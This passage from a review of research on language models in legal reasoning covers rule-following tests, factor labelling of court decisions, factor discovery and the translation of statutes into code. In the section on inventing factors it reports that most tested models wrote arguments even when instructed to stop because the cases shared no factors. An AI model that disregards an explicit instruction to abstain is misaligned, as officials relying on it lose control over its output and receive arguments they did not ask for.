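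The test may understate legal ability, because lawyers don't classify links as strong or weak, and a model could write a persuasive brief without being able to trace blocked paths through a diagram. But applying an unfamiliar set of rules exactly as written is a large part of working with statutes. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary legal questions may hide a model's weakness at this, because the model can adapt an answer it has seen before. No lawyers took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. Newer models would probably do better, and a model that could write and run a short program might make almost no mistakes, since the rules are easy to code.

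Most of the models used more text to reach wrong answers than right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly less. On the second task, GPT-5 used 45 per cent more text for wrong answers. Models probably take longer on hard problems and also get them wrong more often, so this does not show that thinking longer caused the mistakes.

### Inventing factors and missing overrulings

*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025), by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, tested how well language models make arguments, which is a different skill from classifying them. Eight models wrote three-ply arguments from lists of factors in a new case and two precedents. Another language model extracted the factors from each argument, and the researchers compared them with the original lists. When the cases supported an argument, the models avoided inventing factors with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but they often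 left out relevant ones. Inventing factors is similar to, but less serious than, fabricating citations, which has embarrassed lawyers in court.

The models did worse when there was nothing to argue. In one test, the new case and the precedents had no factors in common, and the models were instructed to stop in that situation. Most wrote an argument anyway. HYPO could not have made this mistake, because it cited a precedent only if it shared a dimension with the new case. Unikowsky's experiment with the irrelevant constitutional amendment had a similar result, although he had insisted on an argument and these researchers had told the models not to write one. An official could not rely on such a model to find out whether a precedent helps an applicant.

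A model must also identify whether a precedent is still valid. Li Zhang, Jaromir Savelka and Kevin Ashley tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" when a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later decision overruled the earlier. The models were less reliable on older cases than on modern ones and tended to rely on superficial cues. In open-ended questions they sometimes listed a decision as overruling a case from a later year, even though they could put dates in order when asked a simple question. These results make it less likely that models can learn of changes in the law simply from the text of later judgments. HYPO's builders did not record overrulings either, and a lawyer can look them up in a citation index.

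### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes test a similar kind of care when they nest one exception inside another. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, wrote an imaginary law on spacecraft crews for this purpose. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions, and anybody with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case:

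```
needs_500_hours_and_licence  IF  flight_hours < 1000
                             AND NOT  ( age >= 60  AND NOT  orbital_mission )
```

A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. It answered 61 of 68 problems about the spacecraft law correctly. When the researchers repeated the other seven problems ten times each, it got all 70 answers wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 68 problems right. The strongest models also made no mistakes on 99 problems about two real requirements for British citizenship, whose exceptions were simpler.

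Opus 4.6's score fell to 44 out of 68 when the researchers told it to consider each exemption separately and warned it about nested exceptions. It wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20 instead of none.

By April the failures had largely disappeared. Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 problems correctly with the original prompt, although Anthropic had announced no new version of it. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, answered all 68 correctly. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60. The researchers then wrote 20 harder problems about insurance for construction projects, and four set-ups of current models each answered between 18 and 20 correctly.

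Simpson and colleagues have a commercial reason to stress these failures. Their company, Aethis, is trying out a system for immigration cases in which language models draft rules and a solver applies them, and the paper presents that system as the alternative. The first author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance problems, and no insurance professional checked them. But the researchers have also published corrections that favour the language models. They raised GPT-5.3's score on one set of insurance problems from 27 to 64 per cent after finding that their software had cut off some of its answers. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did badly when told to think less, after a repeat of the test gave 11 correct answers out of 11.

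The repeated tests give little support to the claim that language models cannot follow nested exceptions. They better support the practical warning that a model can change while its name stays the same. An agency that tested a model in March might be using a different one in April and would have to test it again. The change could correct one applicant's result and make another's wrong.

### Rules and standards

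Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a six-week time limit, from standards, such as "reasonable excuse", which require more judgment. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, compared how GPT-5 and American federal judges apply both. They reused an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, in which 61 judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. Nebraska had no cap, so she would receive $750,000.

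Half of the versions placed the court in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others placed it in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard instead and use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both people lived. They also varied the state of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

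GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges chose it in 52 per cent of cases, and they followed the rule more often than the standard. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31 per cent of cases although the law required it in 46 per cent. In one South Dakota version, where the standard required the cap and the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, only 18 per cent of the judges applied the cap.

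Among the other models Posner and Saran tested, the newest ones that reason step by step did best, and Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. Some older models did slightly worse than the judges. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, also tended to avoid the cap. Models have therefore become better at following the law as written from one generation to the next, without anyone encoding the law on car accidents.

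GPT-5 earned its perfect score under narrow conditions. The 200 runs were 25 repetitions of each of eight versions, not 200 separate disputes. GPT-5 also received the briefs and the relevant legal texts, so it did not have to find the law. Most importantly, the experiment deliberately treated the South Dakota standard as having one correct answer. Posner and Saran are unsure whether the standard requires the law of the state where both people lived, and judges who chose otherwise may have been using discretion that it gives them. The experiment shows that GPT-5 will reliably apply a standard once somebody has settled what it means. Similarly, the agency in the benefits example had settled what "reasonable excuse" means, and its seven-day program applied that meaning perfectly.

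### Are the factors already inside the models?

A language model may have learned something like CATO's factors from its training text even if it uses them badly. In October 2026 Zhang and Ashley looked for these factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, the largest of which has about eight billion parameters. Each layer of such a model turns a passage into long lists of numbers, called activations. If the activations differ in a regular way between passages with and without a factor, the model has at least kept the information needed to tell them apart.

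The researchers needed passages in which they knew which factors were present. They had one language model write short accounts of business disputes, a second label them and a third settle disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 with none. One passage describes a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, an example of factor F19, no security measures. People checked a sample of 220 passages and agreed with the labels on 217.

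For each factor, Zhang and Ashley then trained a linear probe, a program that averages each activation over the passage, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The program of Aletras and colleagues treated phrases in Strasbourg judgments in much the same way. Training the probe does not change the language model. The researchers measured the probability that a passage with the factor scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On passages not used to train the probes, this probability was at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models.

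They also used sparse autoencoders, programs that re-describe the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single well-chosen feature gave an average result of about 0.95, and five gave almost 0.99, while five random ones gave little more than 0.5. Some features detected two factors. In the smallest model, the best feature for detecting that somebody could reverse-engineer a product (F16) was also the best for detecting that the defendant had done so (F25), although the law treats these facts differently.

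The probes' high scores are not evidence that the models have legal concepts, because the factors could be found without understanding the passages. A program that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words separated the same passages almost perfectly. A passage about missing security measures will often contain words such as "access" and "restrict", and a program can learn this pattern without representing who was supposed to protect what. The probes could also be detecting vocabulary. Finding factors in real judgments would be harder, since judgments are long, contain several factors at once and report facts that the parties dispute.

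A better test would change the legal facts while keeping the words nearly the same. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures, like the sentences about Acme and Brown that a word-counting program could not tell apart. They also propose suppressing or strengthening a feature to see whether the model's answers change. Until someone does this, the probes show only that the information can be extracted from the model, which may not use it to generate arguments.

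## Using language models to find and label factors, 2023–2026

A factor-based system needs an explicit list of factors and labels for each case, even if small language models already contain something like CATO's factors. SMILE had tried to automate the labelling, using an expert's list. Researchers had always compiled the list itself by reading decisions. Since 2023, they have tried using language models for both tasks.

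### Labelling police stops

Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka, Wesley Oliver and Kevin Ashley studied American court decisions about drivers whom the police suspected of carrying drugs. An officer may detain such a driver only with "reasonable suspicion". The group's expert list has 18 factors, including nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and something in the car that could mask the smell of drugs. In an earlier project, seven law students labelled 211 opinions sentence by sentence, which took two months and cost several thousand dollars.

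In 2023 Gray, Savelka and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over some of this work (*Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*). They gave GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 nearly the same written guidelines as the students had used, followed by 40 sentences at a time. Two newly trained students then labelled 100 other opinions, half of them with a model's suggestion under each sentence. An expert labelled 60 of these opinions for comparison. The last column of the table shows the number of factors that both labellers found in a case, divided by the number that at least one of them found.

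| Compared with the expert | Sentences labelled alike | Cohen's kappa | Factors in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76% | 0.39 | 56% |
| GPT-4 alone | 80% | 0.41 | 63% |
| Students alone | 91% | 0.57 | 73% |
| Students with GPT-3.5's suggestions | 90% | 0.56 | 73% |
| Students with GPT-4's suggestions | 90% | 0.57 | 79% |

GPT-4's 80 per cent is worse than it looks. Roughly nine sentences in ten describe no factor, so a program that never found one would agree with the expert almost 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, then

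κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with the expert clearly less than the students did, though their agreement was also some way short of perfect.

Most of GPT-4's mistakes were probably false alarms. It attached some factor to 89 per cent of the sentences where the expert had found one. But judging by its agreement figures, it labelled about a quarter of all sentences, while the expert labelled about a tenth. It could point readers to promising passages, but its labels needed checking. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (2025), a paper on labelling passages that explain statutory terms, likewise describes the model in this line of work as an assistant rather than an independent annotator.

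Gray and colleagues worried that students would accept the suggestions without thinking. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 86 per cent of sentences, compared with 80 per cent for the expert, so the suggestions may have swayed them a little. Their accuracy hardly changed. The rise from 73 to 79 per cent in the last column is encouraging, but the two figures come from small, different sets of opinions.

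The students in the experiment said that the suggestions helped them work faster, especially at first, but nobody timed them. They still had to read every sentence, including those for which the model had suggested no factor. Reading only the flagged sentences would have saved much more time, but the students would have missed about one in nine of the sentences that contained a factor.

### What labelling costs

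A later study by Iris Schepers and three colleagues at the University of Groningen compared the costs of having GPT-4o, law students and senior scholars annotate decisions of a United Nations committee on economic, social and cultural rights. According to University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2026), GPT-4o matched people on basic annotations and took much less time and money. The students' work needed expert supervision and tidying afterwards, which added to its cost. For correct answers, the researchers relied only on those that several legal and computational experts had produced and reviewed, not on GPT-4o's or the students'.

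GPT-4o did worse at listing the authorities a decision cited. The citations it gave were usually right, but it left many out, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated a prompt. Omissions take more work to correct than invented citations, because a reviewer can look up a citation the model listed but has to reread the decision to find one it missed.

The first draft has become cheap to produce. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general model, to divide Italian tax judgments into separate legal issues and record the facts, legal references, judge's reasoning and outcome for each. This cost about $0.0035 per judgment, or some $1,150 for the roughly 330,000 judgments they processed. The Pittsburgh students' work had cost well over ten dollars an opinion, though for a different and more detailed task.

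The Italian system also compares every citation in the model's output with the text of the judgment and deletes any that do not appear there. It cannot restore citations that the model missed. Two tax law specialists checked the system on 50 judgments. Checking all 330,000 at ten minutes each would have taken 55,000 hours.

The cheapest model to run may not be the cheapest overall. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of American negligence cases, reports total costs of $9 for DeepSeek, $84 for Opus and $103 for Sol. All three found similar amounts of the reasoning that experts had marked, but DeepSeek selected more than twice as many sentences. Paying a lawyer to read the extra sentences could easily cancel out the savings.

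### When the instructions are the problem

Some labelling errors occur because a model misreads the text, and others because the question is poorly defined. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, partly separated the two using 200 Slovak descriptions of drink-driving. Law students and a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recorded details such as the substance used, the type of road and whether the driver had a valid licence. The researchers then revised the definitions and repeated the exercise with the same model.

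Under the new definitions, the share of categories that the model got right rose from 52 to 70 per cent, a large gain without a better model. For the driver's licence, it rose from 28 to 66 per cent. Court decisions often don't mention the licence, and the labeller needs to know whether to assume it was valid in those cases. The students also agreed with each other more. Better instructions may not account for the whole gain, because practice may have helped the students and the reference answers changed along with the definitions.

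The reason for the police check remained difficult to label. If a driver was swerving, the police might have stopped him for a traffic violation or because they suspected he was drunk. Two runs of the same model agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.67) but hardly at all with the reference answers (κ = 0.12). An agency that tested only whether its model gave the same answer twice would have missed this. People also disagreed about the reason, and *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating such disagreement as a sign that the concept itself needs more work.

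For another offence, driving despite a ban, Knap and colleagues used mostly fixed questions and answer formats. The model's kappa with the reference answers was above 0.9 for seven of eleven details. The model did badly on additional traffic violations, which are rare and easy to overlook. Students also had trouble with these. In 18 of their 21 disagreements on this point, one student had recorded a violation that the other had left out.

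Further training can also improve labels. *Lawma*, published in 2025, compared models on 260 legal classification tasks. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally fell short of what legal work requires, while small models with a little extra training on these tasks did far better. Those commercial models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed. Koenecke and colleagues report a similar result for recognising styles of reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions. GPT-4 struggled even with the instructions written for people, while a much smaller trained model came close to human performance. They add that only experts can produce the training examples, and that several experts usually have to label each one and settle their differences. Further training therefore requires some of the labour that the general model was supposed to remove.

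### Discovering the list

Even a perfectly accurate labeller would find only the factors on the list. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, therefore tried to produce a list from the police-stop opinions themselves. Their preprint gives the number of opinions as 174 and the published version as 173. The experiment had five steps.

1. Extracting the analysis. A version of GPT-4 picked out the paragraphs in which the court analysed the stop and reached its conclusion. A lawyer who specialises in these cases checked 103 opinions. On average, the model's selection contained 97 per cent of the factors in the lawyer's selection.

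2. Inducing rough factors. The researchers took 50 opinions in five batches of ten, because models can overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, an open model, to find factors that supported the courts' conclusions. The prompt stated the legal question and explained what a factor is, with CATO's Disclosure-in-negotiations as an example, but gave no other information about police stops.

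3. Refining the list. The rough factors overlapped, since each batch produced its own. A person who did not know this area of law read three opinions and some guidelines, then merged duplicates and tidied the definitions. Separately, the models did the same job from the same guidelines.

4. Relabelling the cases. GPT-4o and Llama 3 went through the opinions and marked which factors on each list were present, turning every case into a row of ones and zeros.

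5. Predicting the outcome. Two standard learning programs tried to work out from these rows whether the court had found reasonable suspicion. One, an elastic net, gives each factor a weight and keeps the weights small. The other, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees.

How the third step divides factors affects which cases a lawyer can distinguish. The paper's example of a refined factor is "Nervous Behavior and Evasive Answers", whereas the expert list keeps nervousness and inconsistent answers separate. Under the combined factor, a driver who trembles while telling a consistent story gets the same label as one who calmly contradicts himself, so a lawyer could no longer distinguish the two cases on that ground.

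Knap and colleagues met a similar problem when they had a model propose which details to record. The model proposed 83 details when it was given 40 descriptions in four small batches, but 44 when it was given all 40 at once. Of the 83, 17 never turned up again. Deleting the rare details would have removed some useful ones. An attempted bribe, for example, appeared in only one of 200 descriptions, but a criminal lawyer would want to know about it.

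### How the lists compared

The courts had found reasonable suspicion in 71 per cent of the police-stop cases, so a program that always predicted suspicion would be 71 per cent accurate. Gray and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which gives such a program no credit. Let TP be the number of cases in which the program correctly predicts suspicion and TN the number in which it correctly predicts none. FP and FN count its wrong predictions of suspicion and of no suspicion. Then

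MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every prediction is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Suppose a test contains 25 cases with suspicion and 10 without, and a program correctly classifies 22 of the first group and 6 of the second. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its MCC is (22 × 6 − 4 × 3) / √(26 × 25 × 10 × 9), or about 0.50.

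These are the scores in the published version, where Gray and colleagues report the same values as in the preprint:

| List of factors | Labelled by | Elastic net | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Expert | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Expert | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Induced by a model, refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Induced by a model, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
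| Fully automatic | Llama 3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Fully automatic | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Gray and colleagues conclude that the method works moderately well with a person involved and needs improvement without one. The Llama results support this. Llama's labels were almost as useful as the expert's when it used the expert's list of factors, and slightly less useful with the human-refined list, but with the automatic list they were nearly useless to the random forest. The GPT-4o results are less clear, because with the elastic net the automatic list scored slightly higher than both of the others.

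Small differences in this table mean little because the researchers tested on only a fifth of the cases, at most about 35 opinions. In the example above, classifying one more case without suspicion correctly would raise the MCC from 0.50 to 0.58. The drop in the score for Llama's automatic list is too large for the small test set to explain, but the order of the three lists under GPT-4o could easily be chance.

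The person who refined the list was not an expert and had read only three opinions. If such a person can bring a rough list close to the expert's, discovering factors may need much less expert time. However, the scores do not measure whether the list makes legal sense.

### What a prediction score misses

Every new list, including the human-refined one, included the officer's training and experience as a factor. Judges often mention it, and it can make an officer's testimony more believable, but they cannot count it against the driver. The lists also included whether a police dog had detected drugs, although in these cases the officer uses the dog only after deciding that there are grounds for suspicion. A specialist would immediately remove both factors, but a prediction program would keep them if they correlated with one outcome, just as the Strasbourg programs relied on the words "district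 prosecutor".

The test can also undervalue a good factor. Llama produced the factor "Use of Disguise or Deception", with the example of wrapping packages in Christmas paper. The researchers traced it to a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Valdivia*, in which a trooper had explained that smugglers gift-wrap packages around the holidays. They had not noticed the passage before and thought the factor might belong on the expert list, at least as a kind of suspicious luggage. A factor that appears in one opinion can hardly affect a prediction score, but it could be a prosecutor's best argument in a later case with similar facts.

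Hindsight also affects this test, as it did with the Strasbourg judgments. The lists came from the part of the opinion where the judge justifies the result, and a judge who upholds a stop has reason to mention every suspicious detail.

For similar reasons, better labels don't necessarily give a better theory of the law. Labels record which factors are present, but a theory also has to explain why each factor matters, how it relates to the others and which side should win when they conflict. A model could label the officer's experience correctly in every opinion, and that factor would still be irrelevant. In the sauce maker's case, everybody could agree that F6, F16 and F21 were present and still disagree about whether the secret was too easy to copy.

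Gray and colleagues also compared the definitions on the lists by converting them into numbers that represent their meaning. Six of Llama's factors resembled nothing on the expert's list, and eight of the expert's resembled nothing on Llama's. Some of Llama's factors were too narrow, such as suspicious behaviour in a high-crime neighbourhood, while "Unusual Behavior" could cover almost anything. This comparison is more informative than a prediction score because it shows an expert which definitions to repair. But it depends on the expert's list being a good standard, so it cannot by itself show that a new factor is an improvement.

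### Insurance factors and degrees

Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, extended factor discovery to insurance disputes, such as those over vehicles. They drew factors from past judgments, the relevant statutes and a language model's own knowledge. The statutes and the model could supply factors missing from a small sample of cases. But a reviewer can't trace a factor that comes only from the model's general knowledge to a particular passage, as they can with a factor drawn from an opinion.

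In a 2025 paper, *Generating Legal Arguments with Automatically Identified Factor Magnitudes*, the Pittsburgh group tried to restore the differences of degree that CATO had lost by replacing HYPO's dimensions with factors. The researchers gave language models a few worked examples, sometimes with dictionary definitions, had them judge how strongly a factor applied in a case, and then used these magnitudes to construct arguments. Faced with a precedent about a driver who was sweating and shaking, for example, a defence lawyer could reply that her client had merely avoided the officer's eyes.

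Magnitudes would have helped with reverse engineering in the trade-secret cases, but they are probably harder to check than plain factors. Two lawyers may agree that a passage shows nervousness but disagree about whether it was slight or severe.

### Leaving the precedents unlabelled

Another way to save labour is to leave old cases unlabelled until someone needs them. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the new case comes with a list of factors but the precedents stay in ordinary prose. For each precedent, a language model first decides whether the new case's factors cover everything in the precedent. If they do, the model picks out which of those factors the precedent contains. A fixed procedure then decides the new case.

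The procedure starts from a default outcome. A relevant precedent with the opposite outcome defeats the default, unless a more specific relevant precedent defeats that one. Suppose a bank approves credit card applications by default. It once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another who had a limited credit history and a low income but a stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second precedent is irrelevant because it involves income and employment, which are not among the new applicant's factors. The first is relevant, so the procedure rejects the application.

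The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. Each test had ten precedents, and the new cases had six to ten factors. They compared the system with a language model that received all the cases in one prompt, with or without instructions for following the procedure. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent, first with rejection as the default and then with approval.

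| Method | Six factors | Eight factors | Ten factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, no instructions | 54 / 60 | 46 / 62 | 18 / 80 |
| One prompt, with instructions | 64 / 54 | 52 / 48 | 28 / 44 |
| Precedents labelled on demand | 24 / 46 | 74 / 66 | 98 / 96 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning becomes more important as cases involve more factors. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the number of factors also changes how hard it is to find the relevant precedents. A new case with all ten factors contains the factors of every possible precedent, so a model that labels every precedent relevant is always right. With six factors, only about one precedent in sixteen is relevant, and the models tended to label too many as relevant. If the precedents' outcomes were evenly split, always giving the default outcome would have been right on about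 seven in ten of the six-factor cases, far more often than the system was.

The ten-factor results show that a fixed procedure applies its own rules more reliably than GPT-4o did from a prompt. But the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched what the procedure gives with perfect labels, and they had assigned most of the precedents' outcomes at random, so the test provides little evidence about whether the decisions were sensible. The system also still needs a list of factors, because somebody has to choose the ones that describe the new case. It saves the work of labelling precedents in advance, but it may overlook the precedent that matters.

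### Which tasks became cheaper

Language models have reduced the work of describing cases more than that of the other five tasks in the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Finding candidate factors also takes less work, since a model can propose them from 50 opinions in a few prompts. Updating is easier too, because a system's builders can define a new factor and run the model over the old cases again instead of rereading them all, much as Knap and colleagues did after revising their instructions.

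People with legal knowledge still have to choose between interpretations, and labelling at scale forces them to make some of those choices earlier. A benefits agency could have a model search ten thousand old applications overnight for parents who had been caring for a sick child. It would first have to decide whether a cold counts as sickness, and whether to assume a parent had no other help if the application doesn't mention any. Someone would then have to read enough of the applications the model had not flagged to estimate how many such parents it had missed.

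## Using language models to turn law into formal rules, 2023–2026

A knowledge-based system needs rules as well as descriptions of cases. Writing the rules can be quick: a student encoded most of the British Nationality Act in two months. But a country has many statutes and keeps amending them. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) estimate that converting one section of tax law into code takes several hours, and the French tax code is about 3,500 pages long. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether language models can write the first draft of the rules.

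### One provision, step by step

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) use a short invented provision on keeping personal data to explain their method for comparing encodings. The provision's first paragraph lets an organisation keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The second requires deletion if (a) the period in the organisation's retention schedule has expired; (b) the person concerned has requested erasure. Vernie and Grabmair deliberately put neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b).

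The translator first picks out the conditions, which here are the legal basis, the expired period and the request. Each then gets a name that a program can use, called a predicate. This already involves a legal choice, because a predicate called `erasure_requested` doesn't settle whether a phone call counts as a request. The translator also has to treat the second paragraph as an exception to the first, and decide how its two conditions combine:

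```
may_keep      IF  legal_basis  AND NOT  must_delete

Version A:    must_delete  IF  period_expired
              must_delete  IF  erasure_requested

Version B:    must_delete  IF  period_expired  AND  erasure_requested
```

The next step is to run test cases. If there is a legal basis, there are four possibilities:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
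| no | no | keep | keep |
| yes | no | delete | keep |
| no | yes | delete | keep |
| yes | yes | delete | delete |

A developer who tested only the first and last rows would find nothing wrong with either version. The second row might describe a hospital whose retention period for a patient's records expired last month, when the patient has not asked for deletion. Version A requires the hospital to delete the records, while version B lets it keep them. Neither result is absurd. Under version B, the hospital could keep old records forever if nobody asked it to delete them, and under version A, a patient could have records erased long before the retention period ended.

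Revising the rules therefore means choosing one interpretation of the law. A language model's draft must also follow one interpretation, and a reviewer who sees only the finished rules may not notice that the law could be read another way.

### Adding to an existing expert system

In 2023 Samyar Janatian and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft decision pathways from legislation. These pathways are the chains of questions that lead a user of a legal advice program to an answer. Graus (2026) reports in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* that evaluators rated 60 per cent of the drafts as equal to or better than ones written by people. This was a good result for an early attempt, but a person would still have had to review every draft to find the worse ones.

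A year later, in *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models*, Billi, Pisano and Sanchi used GPT-4o to extend Facilex, a Prolog system that advises lawyers on when one EU country may refuse another's request for cooperation in a criminal case. They worked on the article about refusing a European arrest warrant. One ground, article 4(6), allows refusal when a person wanted to serve a prison sentence lives in the country that received the warrant and that country undertakes to carry out the sentence.

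The researchers gave GPT-4o the existing rules, the text of the article and the list of facts that Facilex could take as input. They told it not to add new facts, so that the expert kept control over what information users would have to provide. GPT-4o then looked for problems in the rules it had written, the expert chose which problems to pursue, and GPT-4o revised the rules.

All the rules ran, and 23 of their 27 conditions matched the expert's own encoding. GPT-4o added two conditions that the expert considered redundant, stated two others negatively instead of positively, and in one place wrote three rules where the expert had one rule with alternatives. It also tended to write extra sub-rules that followed the wording of the article closely. Builders of statute programs have often wanted this close correspondence, called isomorphism, but this system was not written in that style.

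One of the rejected conditions was that the country had undertaken to carry out the sentence. The expert had left it out because it seemed implicit, but it appears in the article, so another lawyer might prefer GPT-4o's version. The attempt to improve this condition went badly, because GPT-4o replaced it with a check against a list of offences called "offence1, offence2, offence3" and a note for the engineer to fill in the real ones.

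The second task was to add case law. In one judgment, the EU's Court of Justice had explained how to decide whether a person is "staying" in a country. GPT-4o summarised the judgment correctly as requiring an overall assessment of several factors, including the length of the stay and the person's family and economic connections. Billi and colleagues were satisfied with the rule that it then wrote, which in outline was:

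```
overall_assessment  IF  presence  AND  family_connections
                    AND  economic_connections
```

This looks like a mistake. In an overall assessment, a strong factor can usually make up for a missing one, but under this rule somebody who had worked in the country for twenty years and had no relatives there would fail. The researchers did reject other material, such as a legally accurate passage on how judicial authorities exchange information, which was irrelevant to the system. Getting usable rules from the case law took a lot of work on the prompts. The study shows that GPT-4o could produce useful drafts, but the researchers did not time any of this work, so it is unclear whether the expert saved time.

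### Benefits, taxes and permits

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes trials at Georgetown University in 2024 and early 2025 on the rules for food assistance and public health insurance in seven American states. When GPT-4o had to fill in the rules from its training data alone, it got every citizenship and work requirement right and every income and asset limit wrong. The limits differ between states, while the citizenship and work requirements are much the same everywhere. Giving GPT-4o the official policy documents largely solved this problem.

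Asking for the rules in a document did not work because the answers changed with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers had to compile a template by hand that listed which rules to look for. They then had GPT-4o write programs that decide whether somebody is eligible. A short prompt gave unusable code, and a detailed prompt written to correct those faults gave partly correct results. A third method went from a summary to an outline to the final code, but errors carried over from one step to the next and the program did not run. Current models write far better code than GPT-4o, but an agency would still have to supply the latest income limits and decide what belongs in the template.

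Lorenzo and colleagues collected 591 French provisions that people had already translated into Catala, a programming language designed for tax and benefits law in which lawyers and programmers write code together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that 88.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's translations were valid Catala code when the model was given a few similar examples before each task.

Valid code can still misstate the law. In one example from Lorenzo and colleagues, a smaller model translated a provision on housing benefit. The human version applies an amount from 1 January 2023 until the end of September, while the model's almost identical version applies it until the end of December. They scored translations on validity and on similarity to the human version, and a wrong date hardly affects either score. They left tests of the code's behaviour for later work because the few that existed covered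 whole programs.

Graus tested what the generated rules do. The Dutch government has a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for example to put up a wind turbine. The site uses decision models, which are tables of rules that experts wrote by hand. Graus had GPT-5.1 rewrite 95 of these models from the legal text. For 58 of them, the old and new versions could be run on the same inputs, 13,080 combinations in all. On average, the two versions gave the same outcome for 51 to 53 per cent of a model's combinations, even though GPT-5.1 had received the list of questions and possible outcomes in advance.

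This may understate what GPT-5.1 can do. Graus had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and rare combinations of answers counted as much as common ones. Many of the official models also contain a placeholder that is always false, which nobody could infer from the law. In the best of five attempts, half the new models matched the official ones at least 90 per cent of the time. But an agency starting from scratch would have no official model for comparison, so it could not tell which attempt was best.

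Graus also scored how similar the versions were in structure, from 0 to 1. The new model for reporting a turbine's noise scored 0.85 but gave the official outcome only 30 per cent of the time. The one for alarm systems always gave the official outcome but scored only 0.37, because GPT-5.1 had dropped steps that made no difference. Graus concludes that if language models can do the technical modelling, the bottleneck becomes knowledge of the field, since somebody still has to say which questions matter.

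### Vocabularies for the law

Some systems also need an ontology, a structured vocabulary that lists the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. In *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph* (2026), Montenegro, Billami and colleagues had two language models build an ontology for French rules on industrial maintenance. From the same sample of 1,389 articles, GPT-4.1 proposed 75 new types of relation and Mistral Large proposed 44, but only 21 were on both lists. The researchers merged similar labels to shorten the vocabularies, but warn that too much merging can hide important distinctions. They also found basic errors, such as legal sources classified as physical objects.

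*On Measuring Semantic Preservation in Legal Ontology Learning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) measures how much meaning is lost when a language model turns legal text into an ontology. Six models from 2025 answered multiple-choice questions about merger agreements, first from the original text and then from an ontology that the same model had made from it. Accuracy was 8.4 to 27.4 percentage points lower with the ontology, depending on the model and the method.

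The losses were largest for fine distinctions between legal standards. An agreement may let directors change their recommendation to shareholders if keeping it would "more likely than not" breach their duties, or if a breach "could reasonably be expected". Lawyers negotiate over such phrases, but the ontologies tended to reduce them to a single concept of a likely violation. Performance on simple yes-or-no questions barely fell. Some of the drop may come from the format, because the models read the ontologies as ordinary text instead of using a program that reasons with them.

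### Nine encodings of the same law

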